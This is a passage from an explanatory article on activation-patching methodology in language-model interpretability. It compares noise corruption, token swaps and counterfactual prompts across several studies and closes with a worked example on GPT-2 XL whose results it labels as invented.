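| 3 | 5.70 | 0.46 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.48 | 8.0% |

The gain grows almost fivefold, but the share recovered hardly changes, so the noise level matters little for this expert once the effect is normalised. The middle MLPs at the subject could behave differently, because they process the noisy token itself. A stable share also doesn't show that token replacement would give the same result, since every level of noise could have the same flaw.

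Lu and colleagues used one draw of noise per fact and kept a fact only if that draw lowered the logit difference by at least 0.5. Their results therefore describe facts whose recall noise can disrupt, which may not be typical of all the facts stored in the models.

### When noise does almost nothing

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) solved the problem of weak noise effects differently. They gave language models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a customer retention rate. One source sometimes backed its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from 2,400 accounts. Models usually spotted such flaws when they reviewed the claim alone, but in the chat they gave the source nearly as much weight as if its statistics were valid.

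Pradhan and Goley looked for where this influence arises in a 64-layer Qwen model. They added noise to the source's description of its methods and statistics, drawing the noise ten times per prompt, and restored one layer at a time. Restoring the description worked best in the lower layers. At around layers 46 to 52, restoring the end of the prompt began to work better. The layer-by-layer results were almost the same for valid and impossible statistics.

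Pradhan and Goley scored each patch by the share of the damage it repaired, measured on the first digit of the expected answer. On some prompts, noise barely changed the model's prediction of that digit, so even a tiny gain could produce an enormous score. To limit such scores, they raised any score below the 5th percentile to the 5th-percentile value and lowered any score above the 95th to the 95th-percentile value.

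This keeps a few prompts from dominating the average, but the share is still hard to interpret for prompts where the corruption did almost no damage. Filtering out those prompts, as Lu and colleagues did, changes which cases the result describes. Dividing the average gain by the average damage avoids both problems.

Noise was convenient here because the descriptions differ in length, so their tokens don't line up. The valid and impossible statistics are easier to match, differing by only two characters in a public-health version of the chat. But the model gives almost the same estimate for both, so swapping one for the other would leave hardly anything to restore.

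Noise was therefore a reasonable choice, but it limits what the maps can show. Similar curves mean that the model processes both descriptions in similar places, but the difference between the descriptions may still affect its output. Pradhan and Goley used only noise for the tracing. Their better evidence on this point comes from a method without noise, which measures how much each component pushes the output towards the source's estimate. Components pushed less when the methods were nonsense, but not when the statistics were impossible.

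### Separating two influences in one prompt

*Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied errors caused by irrelevant context. Llama-3 8B answers "French" when asked for the original language of the film *A Secret*, but "Japanese" if the prompt begins with a sentence about the Honda Civic.

Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 prompts where the context determined the answer and 1,000 where the question did. They added noise either to the names in the context or to the subject of the question, restored one state at a time, and compared the log probabilities of the two answers. The model began to integrate the question's subject at around layer 8, and information from the context reached the end of the prompt from layer 17 on. They concluded that layers 17 to 24 determine whether the model's answer follows the context.

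Noise let them damage either influence while still comparing the same two answers. Replacing Honda with Ferrari would have introduced a third answer, "Italian", and required them to change the car and its maker together. That would have been inconvenient but possible, since their dataset paired each question with about 3,900 contexts.

They used only noise as the corruption in their main patching experiment, but they also checked the result without noise. On the prompts where the model had answered from the context, they blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the context at layers 17 and 24. This switched 465 of the 1,000 answers to one based on the question. The probability of the context's answer fell by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points when they blocked attention at two random layers.

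On the other prompts, blocking attention to the question in these layers lowered the probability of the question's answer by 8.4 points, compared with 5.7 for random layers. This effect was less specific to these layers than the effect for context, so the noise-free test supports their special role for context more than for the question.

### Fixed counterfactual prompts

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for locating computations in language models. It pairs each original prompt with a fixed counterfactual prompt. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the counterfactual might change the order of the answers. Mueller and colleagues prefer such prompts to noise or constants because every inserted activation is then one the model produces on some input.

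They fix the pairs because the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task, so scores from different counterfactuals aren't comparable.

In the part of the benchmark that tests circuits, Mueller and colleagues keep a circuit active, give the rest of the model its counterfactual values, and measure how far the model's preference between two answers moves from its normal value. They repeat this for circuits of many sizes and combine the results into a distance, where 0 is best.

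They also tested different replacement values for finding the circuits. The first three columns below show distances for circuits found with the same fast approximation of patching. The last column shows how well the method picks out the true connections in a model they trained to contain a known circuit, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Values used to find the circuit | GPT-2 Small, names task | Qwen-2.5, names task | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit (higher is better) |
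|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Learned constants | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |

Counterfactual prompts did best in the first three columns, but Mueller and colleagues point out that this is expected, because the distance is measured with counterfactual prompts. The test against the known circuit doesn't favor them in this way, and there they did slightly worse than the alternatives. However, that test is small, and the highest score on it, 0.81, came from a slower method that also uses counterfactual prompts.

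The benchmark gives a good reason to standardise the second prompt, but weaker evidence that researchers find the right components more reliably with counterfactual prompts. It also doesn't settle the dispute about factual recall, because Mueller and colleagues didn't include Gaussian noise in this comparison and none of their tasks requires a model to complete a fact about a named subject.

### Two ways to damage an image

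Models that process images offer another test of how much the corruption matters. *Where To Look?* (Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh, 2026) examines whether the parts of an image that matter most to a model lie on the object named in the text. The researchers divided each image into small regions, restored the activation for one region at a time, and compared the effect with how much the region overlapped the object.

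In CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, the correlation between effect and overlap was only 0.06 over 100 samples. They then tested six larger models with two corruptions. One was DDPM noise, the kind that image generators learn to remove, and the other was blur. The correlation stayed between −0.02 and 0.09 in every test, but the highest causal scores changed a lot:

| Model | Peak score with DDPM noise | Peak score with blur |
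|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| InternVL | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SmolVLM (one run) | 0.17 | −0.49 |

Noise made the scores less stable than blur did, but its peaks weren't consistently higher or lower. In LLaVA-1.5, the peak had a standard deviation of 0.37 across ten runs with noise and 0.003 with blur. The average of ten noisy runs is therefore uncertain by about 0.12, so the 0.31 difference from blur is probably real, but a single noisy run could easily have hidden it.

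The overall finding, a correlation near zero, held under both corruptions, but the peak heights changed, much as in factual recall. However, a mostly random measurement would also give a correlation near zero. The result would be more convincing if the same regions scored highest under both corruptions. Also, both corruptions that Kumar S and colleagues compared degrade the image, and neither replaces its content. The image pairs in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, which differ in one concept, are closer to a subject swap.

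### What a swap costs

STR limits which facts a researcher can study because each subject needs a matched partner, whereas noise works for any subject. Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs, while CounterFact has thousands of records.

A short program can narrow the gap by grouping subjects by relation and number of tokens, then keeping pairs with different answers, both of which the model gets right. Subjects with unusually long names will still be hard to match. This could bias the results, because the model has to combine the most tokens for those names.

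A researcher who patches only the last subject token or the end of the prompt can also use names of different lengths, copying from the last token of one name to the last token of the other. The positions will then be slightly mismatched, which could matter in models like GPT-2 that add position information to the embeddings.

Token replacement is the better default for a claim about which layers recall a particular fact, because the researcher knows what changed and the corrupted prompt is ordinary text. Noise is useful for a first look at many facts and for passages that have no natural counterpart. If token replacement is impractical, a test that leaves the input intact, such as blocking attention, is a better check on the noise results than more noise.

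### Working through one fact

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the middle MLPs at "Tower" help GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". These steps would make the result much easier to interpret:

1. Check that the model answers "Paris" here and "Kyoto" for the Kinkakuji Temple, the matched subject in Zhang and Nanda's dataset.
2. Prepare several corruptions: landmarks in different cities, names that aren't landmarks, and noise of one to four standard deviations with at least ten draws each. All replacement names should have the same number of tokens as "The Eiffel Tower".
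3. Record the logits of both answers in the clean, corrupted and patched runs.
4. Restore one MLP at a time, then windows of three, five and ten.
5. Repeat the patch with MLP outputs from an unrelated fact.

These are invented results for one window of five MLPs:

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Kyoto" | Logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 | |
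| Noise, corrupted | 11.0 | 9.5 | 1.5 | |
| Noise, patched | 12.6 | 9.4 | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| Landmark swap, corrupted | 8.5 | 15.0 | −6.5 | |
| Landmark swap, patched | 9.4 | 14.4 | −5.0 | 0.11 |
| Non-landmark swap, corrupted | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | |
| Non-landmark swap, patched | 10.9 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 0.14 |

The patch recovers almost three times as large a share of the logit difference after noise as after the landmark swap, but it improves the logit difference by similar amounts, 1.7 and 1.5. Reporting all three runs lets readers see this. The two results still aren't equivalent, because the landmark swap lowers the logit difference more, which leaves more for the patch to restore.

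The non-landmark swap is the fairer comparison with noise. The patch gains 1.0 after this swap and 1.7 after noise. If other non-landmark names gave similar results, the larger gain under noise would be unlikely to come from losing what landmarks have in common.

Measuring the two logits separately also rules out the possibility that the patch only damages the signal from the replacement temple. After the landmark swap, the patch lowers the "Kyoto" logit by 0.6, which such damage could explain, but it raises the "Paris" logit by 0.9 as well.

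Next, the researcher compares the window's gain with the gains from its individual layers. Suppose the five separate gains add up to 0.8 after the non-landmark swap and 0.7 after noise. The window's gain then exceeds that sum by only 0.2 after the swap but by 1.0 after noise. This would suggest that much of the noise peak comes from blocking harmful outputs of the other MLPs.

The researcher should next vary the noise level from two to four standard deviations. If the share stays near 0.31, the exact setting isn't responsible for the higher peak. If the share varies widely, the researcher should report the whole range instead of only the result at three.

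The patch from an unrelated fact tests whether the MLP outputs carry information about the Eiffel Tower. Outputs from a prompt about Big Ben shouldn't favour "Paris" over "Kyoto". If they raise the difference as much as outputs from the Eiffel Tower prompt do, the patch is restoring something more general than information about the Eiffel Tower. In Qwen3, Lu and colleagues found a gain of 0.46 when they patched in an expert's output from the right fact, and a change of −0.03 when they used its output from another fact.

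To show where GPT-2 XL recalls facts in general, the researcher would need to repeat the procedure on several hundred facts, choose the window using half of them, and measure the window's effect on the other half.
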